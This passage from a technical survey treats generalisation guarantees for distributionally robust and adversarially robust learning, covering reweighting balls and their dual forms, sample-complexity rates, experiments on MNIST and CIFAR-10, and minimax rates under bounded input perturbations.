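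For any distribution in the ball, the ordinary excess risk of a predictor is at most its excess robust risk plus 4ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the same rates hold under every permitted shift, up to that added term. Squared error is not Lipschitz on unbounded data and needs a separate analysis. Liu and colleagues obtain a rate of n^(−2s/(2d+5s)) for the part of the bound that does not involve ρ. With ten inputs and s = 2, this rate is n^(−2/15), slower than the minimax rate of n^(−2/7) without any shift.

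The term ρK depends on how well the network approximates the target away from the data. If some network were within ε of the target at every point the shifted data can reach, the losses of the network and the target would differ by at most a constant times ε there. By the stability inequality for robust risks, their robust risks would then differ by at most the same amount, at every radius and for every K.

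## What is guaranteed against reweighting of the population?

A reweighting changes only how common each kind of data point is, whereas the shifts in a Wasserstein ball can move the points themselves. Suppose a tenth of the forester's districts are pine plantations, which burn more readily than other woodland, and the plantations are not labelled in the data. A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on the plantations. If plantations spread to half the districts, such a model's risk rises, although every new district resembles some district in the sample.

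### The ball of reweightings

An f-divergence measures how uneven the weights L = dQ/dP of a distribution Q are by the average of φ(L) under P, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The Cressie–Read family has one such function for each order k above 1:

φ(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Since L has mean 1, the ball of radius ρ contains exactly the Q with

E L^k ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

We write c for the k-th root of the right-hand side. The robust risk R_k(P, f) is the largest risk of f over this ball.

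Suppose Q puts all its mass on a group that makes up a share α of the population. Then L is 1/α on the group and 0 elsewhere, and E L^k = α^(1−k). The ball therefore contains Q whenever α is at least (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k−1)). At k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, this threshold is the 10% found earlier. The robust risk is at least the average loss on any group at least this large, including groups that nobody has identified. The ball also contains milder shifts, such as one that doubles the share of plantations.

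### The dual form

Like the Wasserstein robust risk, R_k(P, f) reduces to a search over one number, here a threshold η on the loss:

R_k(P, f) = min { η + c (E (f − η)₊^(k*))^(1/k*) }, over all real η,

where k* = k/(k − 1) and (f − η)₊ is f − η if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One half follows from Hölder's inequality. For any Q in the ball and any η,

R(Q, f) = η + E[L(f − η)] ≤ η + E[L(f − η)₊] ≤ η + (E L^k)^(1/k) (E (f − η)₊^(k*))^(1/k*),

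and the k-th root of E L^k is at most c. Both inequalities are equalities when L is proportional to (f − η)₊^(1/(k−1)), and the best η is the one at which these weights use up the whole budget. (If the largest loss occurs on a large enough share of the population, no such η exists and the robust risk is simply the largest loss.) Zhou and Liu derive the formula from a more general one by Shapiro, which covers every f-divergence and has a second variable for the radius.

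The worst-case distribution gives no weight to points with losses below η. For example, let the losses be uniform on [0, 1], with k = 2 and ρ = 4.5. The best η is 0.867, and the worst-case weight rises from 0 at η to 15 at a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.5 and the robust risk is 0.956.

If we hold the smallest share α fixed and let k grow, k* tends to 1 and c tends to 1/α. The limit is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR),

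CVaR = min { η + E (f − η)₊ / α }, over all real η.

For continuous losses this is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the population. In the uniform example with α = 0.1, it is 0.95. The corresponding ball contains every Q whose weights never exceed 1/α.

Duchi and Namkoong consider data from several groups with different means, where the learner must predict every point by one fixed vector under squared error. With α = 1, the best prediction is the overall mean. As α falls to 0, it moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group means, although the learner never sees a group label. In other problems, the robust objective doesn't change the best coefficients. For example, if a linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the robust risk at every radius.

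### A bound for one model and then for a class

For a fixed f with losses in [0, M], where M is at least 1, and for n at least 3 and at least k, Duchi and Namkoong prove that with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t)

|R_k(Pₙ, f) − R_k(P, f)| ≤ 10 M c² b n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)),

where b is the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). Their proof uses a concentration inequality for convex functions to show that the robust empirical risk stays close to its mean, and then bounds the difference between that mean and the robust risk.

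To extend the bound to a class, they take a cover in the supremum metric and apply the union bound to its members. The stability inequality bounds the rounding error in each robust risk by the radius of the cover, and t must grow by the metric entropy. For a class with d bounded parameters, the excess robust risk of the robust empirical minimiser is then of order

√(d log n) · n^(−1/max(k*, 2)).

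The rate is n^(−1/2) for k ≥ 2 and slower for smaller k. In the table below, each radius is set so that all the weight can fall on 10% of the population but on no smaller share. The last column gives the largest probability that a distribution in the ball can assign to an event with probability one in four million under P.

| Order k | k* | Radius ρ | Rate, without logarithms | Increase in n that halves it | Largest probability of the rare event |
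|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 0.15% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.88 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1.1% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 2.49 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 4.1% |

The constants are large. For a single model with losses in [0, 1], k = 2, ρ = 4.5 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound falls to 0.1 only at about 194 million samples. The factor c/(c − 1) grows without limit as ρ shrinks, and exceeds 1,000 at k = 2 and ρ = 0.001, although the distributions in a ball that small hardly differ from P. For the class, Duchi and Namkoong replace the 10 with 60, but the argument above needs only about 22.

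### Why small orders are slow

The slow rates come from rare events with high loss. Let the loss be M on an event of probability p and 0 elsewhere. Giving the event weight w uses about p w^k of the budget k(k − 1)ρ, so w can be of order p^(−1/k), and the robust risk is of order

M p w = M p^(1 − 1/k) = M p^(1/k*).

Now let p = 1/(4n). A sample of n points misses the event with probability about 78%. Such a sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from a population in which the event is impossible and the robust risk is 0. Any estimate based on it must therefore be wrong for one of the two populations by at least half the first population's robust risk, which is of order n^(−1/k*). With a million points, M = 1 and k = 1.25, the robust risk is 0.041 in the first population and 0 in the second.

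Duchi and Namkoong turn this argument into a lower bound for every estimator, and add the usual lower bound of order n^(−1/2). They also prove lower bounds at the same rates for the excess robust risk of every learning method, using the losses θx with θ in [−M, M] and x in [−1, 1]. Their exponent of n is therefore optimal for each k, but they leave open the best dependence on the number of parameters.

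The worst population in these lower bounds can change with n. For one fixed population, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the parameters of the robust minimiser are asymptotically normal with errors of order n^(−1/2) for every k above 1. Their result requires the loss to have a finite moment of order 2k* and the dual problem to have a unique, well-curved minimum.

### What a single scale costs

Duchi and Namkoong use a cover at one scale, not an entropy integral. This costs only logarithms for a class with few parameters, but more for a richer class. If the metric entropy is A u^(−a) and k is at least 2, the excess robust risk is at most of order

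u + √(u^(−a) / n),

up to logarithms, and the two terms balance at u = n^(−1/(2+a)). For the forester's curves with Lipschitz constant 1, a is 1 and the rate is n^(−1/3), whereas chaining gives n^(−1/2) for ordinary risk. For k below 2, the same calculation gives n^(−2/(k*(2+a))).

Chaining does not apply directly because the robust risk is not an average. The dual form contains one, however, namely the moment A(f, η) = E (f − η)₊^(k*). For a < 2, the entropy integral bounds the gap between this moment and its sample version, over all f and all relevant η, by order 1/√n. The difficulty is the root. If the true moment is x and the sample moment is a smaller number y, then

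x^(1/k*) − y^(1/k*) ≤ (x − y)^(1/k*), and also x^(1/k*) − y^(1/k*) ≤ (x − y) y^(−1/k) / k*.

The right-hand inequality keeps the rate n^(−1/2) if the moments at the best thresholds stay bounded away from zero. In the uniform example, the moment is 0.00079, and the root and the factor c together multiply the error by about 56. But if the loss is almost always 0 with a rare spike, the moment is close to zero and only the left-hand inequality is useful.

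### Zhou and Liu's bound through Rademacher complexity

Zhou and Liu use the left-hand inequality, which needs no condition on the moments. They bound the gap between the moments by the Rademacher complexity of the functions (f − η)₊^(k*). These functions are Lipschitz in f − η on the bounded range that matters, so their complexity is at most a constant times that of F, plus a term of order 1/√n for the search over η. The moments are then within order n^(−1/2) of each other, and the k*-th root turns this into an excess robust risk of order

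n^(−1/(2k*)).

For k = 2 this rate is n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) from a supremum cover of a class with few parameters. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times as much. The table compares the rates without logarithmic factors.

| Order k | One-scale cover, few parameters | One-scale cover, a = 1 | Rademacher complexity, any a below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−3/8) |
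| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/9) | n^(−1/6) |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | n^(−2/15) | n^(−1/10) |

For k up to 2, the one-scale cover gives the faster rate for every a below 2. For larger k, the root slows the rate less, and Zhou and Liu's bound can be faster for rich classes. For the ten-feature linear classifiers with hinge loss, with k = 2, ρ = 4.5 and a failure probability of 0.05, Duchi and Namkoong's bound falls to 0.1 at about 89 billion samples, and Zhou and Liu's at about 33 trillion.

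Zhou and Liu's approach still works for closed intervals on the real line, where supremum covers fail. Their theorem formally assumes a bounded domain and upper semicontinuous losses. The intervals are their own example, but they satisfy neither assumption, because the real line is unbounded and the loss on points labelled 1 is the indicator of an open set. However, the argument above does not use any distance on the domain, so it covers the intervals too.

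Duchi and Namkoong asked whether Rademacher complexity, or a localised version of it, could replace covering numbers in their bounds. Zhou and Liu show that the ordinary version can, but with a slower rate for k up to 2. They do not treat the localised version.

### Sharp rates for the zero-one loss

For classification with the zero-one loss, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, recover the fast rate without a supremum cover. They use a known fact about this loss, that the robust risk of a classifier depends only on its ordinary error rate p. If we replace the weights on the misclassified points by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified points, the probability of an error does not change and the divergence does not rise. The worst-case weights therefore take only two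 values. For k = 2 the robust risk is

p + √(2ρ p(1 − p)) for p up to 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 beyond that.

With ρ = 4.5, an error rate of 1% becomes a robust risk of 31%.

The robust risk never falls as the ordinary zero-one risk p rises, so a classifier that minimises the ordinary empirical risk also minimises the robust empirical risk. Robust training can therefore produce a different classifier only if it replaces the zero-one loss with a surrogate, such as the hinge loss, or if it chooses differently among classifiers that all have a robust empirical risk of 1.

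The sample size still has to be larger than for ordinary risk, because the map from p to the robust risk is steep near zero. For a class of VC dimension V, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that ERM reaches an excess robust risk of ε with a sample of order

(V + log(1/δ)) · max{ 1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^max(k*, 2) },

up to logarithms, and that no method can do better by more than such factors. The exponent of n is the same as Duchi and Namkoong's, and the bound becomes the classical one as ρ tends to 0. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the two powers become 1/ε and 1/ε^(k*). At k = 2, robustness then changes the cost from 1/ε to 1/ε².

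The proof accounts for where the map is steep. A classifier's sample error rate deviates from p by about √(pV/n) + V/n, which is small when p is small. We take V/n = 0.0001, k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, and ignore constants and logarithms.

- At p = 0.05 the deviation is about 0.002 and the map multiplies it by 7, which gives 0.016.
- At p close to 0 the deviation is about 0.0001, and the map turns it into 3√0.0001 = 0.03.
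- The inequality for roots that Zhou and Liu use combines the largest deviation of any classifier, about 0.01, with the steepest part of the map, which gives 3√0.01 = 0.3.

The last combination never occurs, because classifiers with error rates near zero do not have deviations of 0.01. Localisation excludes this combination, so for the zero-one loss it achieves what Duchi and Namkoong had hoped. These papers leave open whether a localised bound holds at the same rate for general bounded losses.

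### Other divergences

In *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, Li (2026) finds how many samples it takes to estimate the robust risk of one loss with values in [−B, B]. This number depends on how fast g(w) = φ(w)/w grows. Under any Q in the ball, points with weight above w have a total probability of at most ρ/g(w), so capping the weights at w changes the robust risk by at most Bρ/g(w). If g grows without limit, some cap makes this change smaller than the target accuracy ε. We can then estimate the capped risk from samples, and the size of the cap determines how many we need.

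| Divergence | Samples for accuracy ε, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| CVaR at share α | B² / (α ε²) |
| Cressie–Read, k above 1 | (B/ε)^max(k*, 2) |
| Kullback–Leibler | exponential in ρB/ε |
| Total variation, Hellinger, Cressie–Read with k below 1 | no number is enough for every P |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the limit of the Cressie–Read family as k falls to 1. Its ratio g grows only like log w, so the cap must be exponentially large. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that, within a KL ball of radius ρ, the probability of an event can rise from a small p to about ρ/log(1/p). With ρ = 2.30, which again makes 10% the smallest share, the probability of the one-in-four-million event can rise to 18%. The error in the estimated robust risk therefore falls only like 1/log n. Li proves lower and upper bounds that grow like exp(ρB/(4ε)) and exp(4ρB/ε), so the constant in the exponent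 is uncertain by a factor of 16.

For total variation, φ(w) = |w − 1| and g stays below 1, so for any event with positive probability under P, however rare, the ball contains a distribution that raises it to a fixed probability. No sample size can rule out such an event. Li notes that this difficulty disappears if the ball may also contain distributions that put mass where P has none, because the robust risk then no longer depends on whether an event is very rare or impossible.

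Li lists the extension from one loss to a class of models as an open problem. If the class has finite supremum-metric covers, a union bound over a cover at a scale of order ε, as used by Duchi and Namkoong, is enough. Li's sample sizes depend on the failure probability δ only through log(1/δ), so the union bound multiplies them by at most about the metric entropy at that scale. For KL balls, this factor matters little compared with the exponential factor in the sample size. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the KL rate for general VC classes open.

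CVaR is the easiest case, because k* = 1 and the dual form has no root. Chaining over the functions (f − η)₊ gives an excess CVaR of order (C(F) + M)/(α√n) whenever the entropy integral is finite. The factor 1/α is larger than the 1/√α in Li's result for a single loss, but it is unavoidable if the losses are only assumed to have a bounded second moment. Under that assumption, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the excess CVaR of the empirical minimiser is of order √(d log n / n)/α for a class of pseudo-dimension d, a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions. It also proves a lower bound with the same dependence on α and n. In the worst case, the whole second moment comes from a very large loss that occurs with probability about 1/n.

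### Experiments

The theorems give no rule for choosing k and ρ. Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by outcome into five groups, holding out a fifth of each, and choosing the pair with the smallest loss on the worst held-out group.

In one of their experiments, the hidden minority consists of typed digits. They replaced between 0 and 600 images of each digit in the MNIST training set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones. The training data did not mark which images were typed. They then trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on 4,509 features from a neural network, both by ERM and by the robust method with k = 2 and various ρ. The table gives the error on typed test digits in per cent, with ρ = 50 for the robust classifier.

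| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.17% | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.00 | 10.83 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1%, and robust training raised it by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. With no typed digits in training, robust training also raised the error on the typed digit 6, from 35.63% to 38.39%. A ball with k = 2 and ρ = 50 can put all its weight on any group that makes up at least 1/101 of the data. The typed digits are a large enough group only in the last two rows, so the robust risk bounds their average training loss only in those rows. In the first row, the training data contain no typed digits to reweight, so the theory does not support the small improvement there.

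Duchi and Namkoong's other classification experiment used 12,000 training photographs of dogs, 100 for each of 120 breeds. They trained one logistic classifier per breed on 12,000 standard image features and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed had one of the five highest scores. Robust training raised the accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and the overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. Accuracy on the breeds that ERM classified poorly improved as ρ increased to 10 and then declined. A robust objective should normally reduce average performance somewhat, so the rise in overall accuracy suggests that something else contributed. They conjecture that the robust objective acted as a regulariser, in which case the experiment does not isolate the effect of robustness.

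Zhou and Liu simulated a linear classifier with hinge loss. The features were independent standard normal variables, and the label was the sign of a fixed linear score, flipped with probability 0.1. They trained by gradient descent on the weights and η together.

- With five features, the test loss fell faster with the sample size for larger k. At small samples the error was higher for larger k, which they attribute to the constants in their bound.
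- With k = 2 and 5, 15 or 20 features, scaled so that the inputs had similar lengths, the gap between test and training risk grew with the number of features.
- With 100 training points and k = 2, a stronger penalty on the squared length of the weight vector reduced the gap.

The faster decay for larger k is consistent with the rate n^(−1/(2k*)), but up to k = 2 it is equally consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's n^(−1/k*), so the simulation cannot distinguish the two rates. Gaussian features also make the hinge loss unbounded, so the experiment does not satisfy the assumptions of either theorem.

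## What is guaranteed against adversarially perturbed inputs?

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the population moves on average, so a few points may move much further than the radius. An adversary can move every test input, but none by more than a fixed distance ρ. In the usual example, the adversary changes each colour value of a photograph too little for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version.

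The adversarial loss of f at a data point (x, y) is

f⁺(x, y) = sup f(x′, y), over all x′ in the domain with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

The attacker changes the input but not the outcome. The adversarial risk of f is the average of f⁺ over P, and adversarial training is ERM with f⁺ in place of f. In practice, a few steps of gradient ascent on the input approximate the supremum in f⁺.

Suppose the forester's dryness meter can be wrong by up to ρ = 0.1. If h is a straight line with slope b and the loss is absolute error, the adversarial loss is |h(x) − y| + 0.1|b| whenever x is at least 0.1 from both ends of the interval. Adversarial training therefore favours flatter lines than ordinary ERM does.

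### One cover for every radius

If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, then by the stability argument for perturbed inputs, a u-cover of the predictors gives an Lu-cover of the adversarial losses at every perturbation radius.

Adversarial loss does not need the search over Lagrange multipliers that a Wasserstein ball required, because each data point has its own fixed set of permitted inputs. The adversarial risk is an ordinary average over P, so the theory of ERM applies directly. The expected excess adversarial risk is at most 24 C(F)/√n for every ρ. For the forester's lines this is about 18/√n, whether the meter is exact or wrong by 0.1.

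The radius can still enter through the domain, which must contain the perturbed inputs. If the original inputs have length at most r₀ and the attacker may leave that ball, the cover must extend to length r₀ + ρ. Deng and colleagues avoid this by letting the attacker choose only inputs inside the domain, and their bound for ReLU networks under a general Lipschitz loss then holds unchanged for adversarial training. With losses in [0, 1], weights in [−1, 1] and L = 1, the expected excess adversarial risk is at most

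48 (√(log C₊ − log G) + √(S − H)) / √n.

For one input and a hidden layer of 128 units, this is about 2,970/√n, which falls to 0.1 at about 880 million samples. Deng and colleagues do not extend their faster rate in the same way. That rate needs the variance condition, and the proof of the condition for squared loss relies on excess risk being equal to squared distance from the regression function, which does not hold in general for adversarial squared loss.

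For Lipschitz predictors, More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, remove even the dependence through the domain. Their predictors have Lipschitz constant L in the input, the predictions and outcomes lie in [−1, 1], and the loss is squared error. Let h⁺(x) and h⁻(x) be the largest and smallest predictions within distance ρ of x. One of these two always gives the worst squared error, so

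f⁺(x, y) = max { (h⁺(x) − y)², (h⁻(x) − y)² }.

Both h⁺ and h⁻ again have Lipschitz constant L, because moving x moves the whole ball of permitted inputs with it, so it is enough to cover pairs of Lipschitz functions on the original domain. For a connected domain of diameter D in d dimensions, the metric entropy of the adversarial losses is at most a constant times ((1 + LD)/u)^d, which does not depend on ρ. The exponent d is the same as for ordinary losses, and for d ≥ 3 the Rademacher complexity is of order (1 + LD) n^(−1/d).

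### Robust accuracy on new data

These upper bounds do not change with ρ, but the gap between training and test accuracy does. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports results for a deep image network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the network classified about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Without an attacker, the gap is much smaller.

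In the same year, Schmidt and co-authors proved that such a gap can be inherent to the problem. When the inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with different centres in d dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary classification, but robust classification needs on the order of √d.

This calculation shows where √d comes from. The centres are θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. The dimension d is 10,000, and the noise has standard deviation 5 in each coordinate. The learner averages the products yᵢxᵢ to get a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x.

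- With one example, the score of a new point has mean about 10,000 and standard deviation about 2,550, so the classifier errs on fewer than one point in 10,000.
- An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 20,300. The classifier then gets nearly every point wrong.
- With 16 examples, the averaging has removed most of the noise in w. The attack lowers the score by only 6,500, and the remaining 3,500 is more than four standard deviations.

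Most of the attacker's power comes from the noise in w, and averaging that noise away takes a number of examples on the order of its variance. Ordinary classification needs only one example as long as the variance is at most of order √d, and at that limit averaging the noise away takes on the order of √d examples. This is consistent with the covering bound, which for linear classifiers requires more examples than features with or without an attacker. The bound is far too large in both cases, so it does not show the difference between them.

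Rice and co-authors described a second effect, robust overfitting, in 2020. Soon after the first learning rate reduction, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while the adversarial training loss keeps decreasing. They found that explicit regularisation and data augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

The effect has persisted. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

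| Training method | Attacked test images, best epoch | Attacked test images, last epoch | Unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.91 | 45.16 | 84.80 |
| Wasserstein robust training | 53.23 | 46.60 | 83.87 |
| Wasserstein plus reweighting | 51.95 | 48.58 | 83.34 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which adds a Kullback–Leibler ball to the Wasserstein ball and so in effect gives more weight to the training images with the largest adversarial losses. The method more than halves the decline, but its best epoch is about one point below that of standard training, so it mainly helps those who do not stop early.

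They also prove that, with high probability, their training loss is at least the adversarial risk. The proof uses a cover of the space of data points instead of the function class, and needs n to exceed a multiple of the number of balls in that cover. They cite an intrinsic dimension of about 26 for CIFAR-10. Covering a 26-dimensional cube with balls whose radius is a tenth of its width takes 5²⁶ balls, more than 10¹⁸, so the guarantee is of no use for 50,000 training images. In February 2026, More and colleagues described low robust training error with high test error as a persistent challenge.

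### Bounds in which the radius appears

For linear classifiers the effect of ρ can be calculated exactly. Let the labels be 1 and −1, and let the attacker change each coordinate of x by at most ρ. The best attack moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score y w·x by ρ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The Rademacher complexity of the attacked scores is therefore

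E sup { w·v − ρ s ‖w‖₁ }, with v = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s = (1/n) Σ σᵢ.

Flipping all the random signs and replacing w by −w changes only the sign in front of ρ. The average of the two suprema is at least the supremum of w·v alone, so an attack never lowers the complexity. If the weight vectors have Euclidean length at most W, the sum of absolute weights can reach W√d, and the attack adds at most ρW√d/(2√n). The complexity under attack is at least about 0.35 ρW√d/√n, because a weight vector whose entries are all equal in size achieves that.

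Yin and colleagues prove matching bounds of this kind and show that the dependence on d is unavoidable unless the learner limits ‖w‖₁. In their experiments, a penalty on ‖w‖₁ reduced the adversarial generalisation error, and the gap grew with the number of features.

The added term is small in the CIFAR-10 experiments. These images have 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so with ρ = 8/255 the attack adds at most 0.87 W/√n. If a typical colour value is one half, the images have length about 28 and the ordinary complexity is at least 19 W/√n. The attack then raises the complexity of a linear class by less than 5%, far too little to explain a fall from 96% to 47%.

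Deep networks are harder to analyse. The standard norm-based bound from 2017 covers the possible outputs Wx of each layer at the sampled inputs, with the inputs held fixed. An attacker chooses x after seeing W, so the inputs change with the weights. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares the ways around this problem. The table gives the factor by which each bound exceeds the ordinary one, for networks with d inputs, width m and depth q.

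| Bound | Object covered | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and co-authors (2020), two layers | attacked outputs of two-layer networks | √(dm) in general, none in width under further assumptions |
| *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) | weight matrices | at least √m |
| Mustafa and co-authors (2022) | ordinary losses on an enlarged sample | at least √(qd) |
| Xiao and colleagues | weight matrices, for all perturbed inputs at once | none, apart from the size of the perturbed inputs |

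Mustafa and co-authors replace the ball of perturbations with a finite grid and add every grid perturbation of every training point to the sample. This is the reduction to K alternatives per input, and the metric entropy grows with log K. A grid with 10 values per coordinate has 10^3072 points for CIFAR-10 images, so log K is about 7,074. For linear scores, the entropy bound at scale 0.1 contains 400 log K, which is about 2.8 million. Covering the 3,072 weights directly gives an entropy bound of about 9,400.

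Xiao and colleagues use one finite set of weight matrices that works for every input the attacker might choose. They assume that the absolute values of the entries of W sum to at most a. Such a matrix is an average of matrices with a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. Draw k of these at random with the right probabilities and let W′ be their average. The expected sum of squared entries of W − W′ is at most a²/k, so for some draw

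‖Wx − W′x‖ ≤ (a/√k) ‖x‖ for every x at once.

There are at most (2dm)^k such averages for a layer with d inputs and m outputs. If B is the greatest length of a perturbed input, the layer therefore has a cover in the supremum metric at scale u with metric entropy about (aB/u)² log(2dm), which depends on the width and the dimension only through the logarithm. For linear scores with a million features, a = B = 1 and u = 0.1, the entropy is at most about 1,450. If the only constraint on the weight vector is that its length is at most 1, the entropy is at least 2.3 million.

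Combining the layers gives a gap between adversarial risk and adversarial training loss of order

(L B s₁s₂…s_q / √n) (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2), up to logarithms,

where sᵢ is the largest factor by which the i-th weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Without an attacker the bound is the same, with the length of the original inputs in place of B. An attack on each colour value raises B by at most ρ√d, or 1.74 for CIFAR-10, compared with an image length of about 28. The bound for deep networks therefore rises by about 6%, so it too leaves the observed gap unexplained.

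Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, treat the attack as a Wasserstein shift. Moving each input to its worst permitted position moves the population by at most ρ, so the adversarial risk is at most the robust risk over the order-1 Wasserstein ball. They then adapt the proof of Lee and Raginsky. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk of every f in the class is at most

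R(Pₙ, f) + λ_f ρ + [48 C(F) + 12√π Λ diam + M √(log(1/δ)/2)] / √n.

Here λ_f is the smallest penalty per unit of distance that always offsets the increase in loss from moving a sampled point, and is at most L if the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the data point. Λ is the length of the range of penalties that the proof must search. Both terms containing ρ are meant to vanish at ρ = 0, but generally only the first does. As ρ tends to 0, the range for each single loss shrinks to a point, but different losses have different points, so the range for the whole class generally keeps a positive length. At large radii Λ is at most M/ρ, because a strong attacker makes the losses more alike.

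The robust risk over a Wasserstein ball can also overstate the adversarial risk. The loss f₁ jumps to 10 at the point 1, just beyond data spread uniformly over [0, 1]. An attacker who can move each point by at most ρ = 0.02 can push only the points above 0.98 over the jump, so the adversarial risk is 0.2. The robust risk over the order-1 ball of the same radius is 2.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, under a condition on the distribution of the inputs, a predictor that fits n noisy points in d dimensions with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs at least about nd parameters, many more than it needs just to fit the points. They called this the law of robustness and left open how it relates to robust generalisation. Wu and co-authors later showed that, for arbitrary bounded distributions, the Lipschitz constant of a predictor that fits the points may have to grow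 like n^(1/d).

More and colleagues connect the two through the adversarial loss class. Their argument has three steps.

1. Suppose a predictor with Lipschitz constant L has an ordinary training error of σ² − ε, below the noise variance σ². An attack changes each prediction by at most Lρ, so the adversarial training error is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².
2. The adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk, which is at least σ². The gap between test and training error is therefore at least σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².
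3. The gap is also at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses plus a confidence term, and the complexity is of order (1 + LD) n^(−1/d) by their covering bound.

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.09, L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.09. When the sample is large, the complexity is too small to allow this gap, so L must be larger. Solving for L gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d) at ρ = 0. For a fixed positive ρ, the bound stops growing once Lρ reaches 0.2, which happens at L = 4 when ρ = 0.05. More and colleagues conclude that the order of the Lipschitz bound depends on the radius in a local analysis of the class, but stays at n^(1/d) for the class as a whole.

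The dependence on ρ comes from the proof. The first step assumes only that the ordinary training error is small, so the argument with ρ = 0 applies to the same predictor and gives the larger lower bound. The local analysis restricts the class to predictors whose squared adversarial loss has a small mean. This adds a term √(r/n) but leaves the n^(−1/d) term, because localisation does not improve the rate for entropy exponents above 2.

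### The best possible rate under attack

A minimax rate shows what an attack costs when the learner may use any method. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, find it for regression functions h of smoothness s on the d-dimensional unit cube. They measure an estimate ĥ by the average of the largest |ĥ(x′) − h(x)|² that the attacker can cause, so the target is the true value at the original input. Up to constants, the smallest worst-case error is

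ρ^(2 min(s, 1)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The second term is the ordinary minimax rate, and the first does not shrink with more data. Suppose h has slope 1 in some direction. The attacker can turn both x and a point at distance ρ from it in that direction into the same input x′. The learner makes one prediction at x′, but the two true values differ by ρ, so the prediction is wrong by at least ρ/2 for one of them, even if the learner knows h exactly. The best function in the class also makes this error, so it is part of the adversarial risk but need not appear in the excess adversarial risk.

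The attack changes the order of the error only above a critical radius, where the error from the attack equals the error from ordinary learning. With ten input variables and a million samples, ignoring constants, the critical radius is 0.28 for s = ½, 0.32 for s = 1, 0.14 for s = 2 and 0.03 for s = 5. Beyond s = 1, greater smoothness speeds up ordinary learning but does not reduce the error from the attack, so smaller attacks are enough to change the order.

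An estimator that is accurate in root-mean-square distance need not achieve these rates. Peng and Yang consider an estimate on [0, 1] that is badly wrong at about eⁿ evenly spaced points and right everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is zero, but an attacker with ρ = e⁻ⁿ can reach a bad point from every input. Their own estimator divides the cube into cells of side about max(ρ, n^(−1/(2s+d))) and fits one polynomial per cell to the nearby data. A version that needs to know neither s nor ρ loses at most a logarithmic factor. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) had earlier treated the largest error over the whole domain, for attackers with the same set of shifts at every input.

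The result is also relevant to TRADES, a common alternative to adversarial training that minimises the ordinary error plus the largest change in the prediction within the permitted set. For squared loss with equal weights on the two parts, the TRADES objective minus the noise variance is between ½ and 5 times the risk as Peng and Yang define it. They leave open whether adversarial training reaches the minimax rate.

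### A class that adversarial training cannot learn

For zero-one loss, even simple classes have no finite cover in the supremum metric. The VC dimension, which can replace covering numbers for ordinary risk, can also do so for the robust risk of linear classifiers, though not in general. Cullina and co-authors showed in 2018 that an attacker does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that for some of these classes no method that returns a member of the class, such as adversarial training, succeeds.

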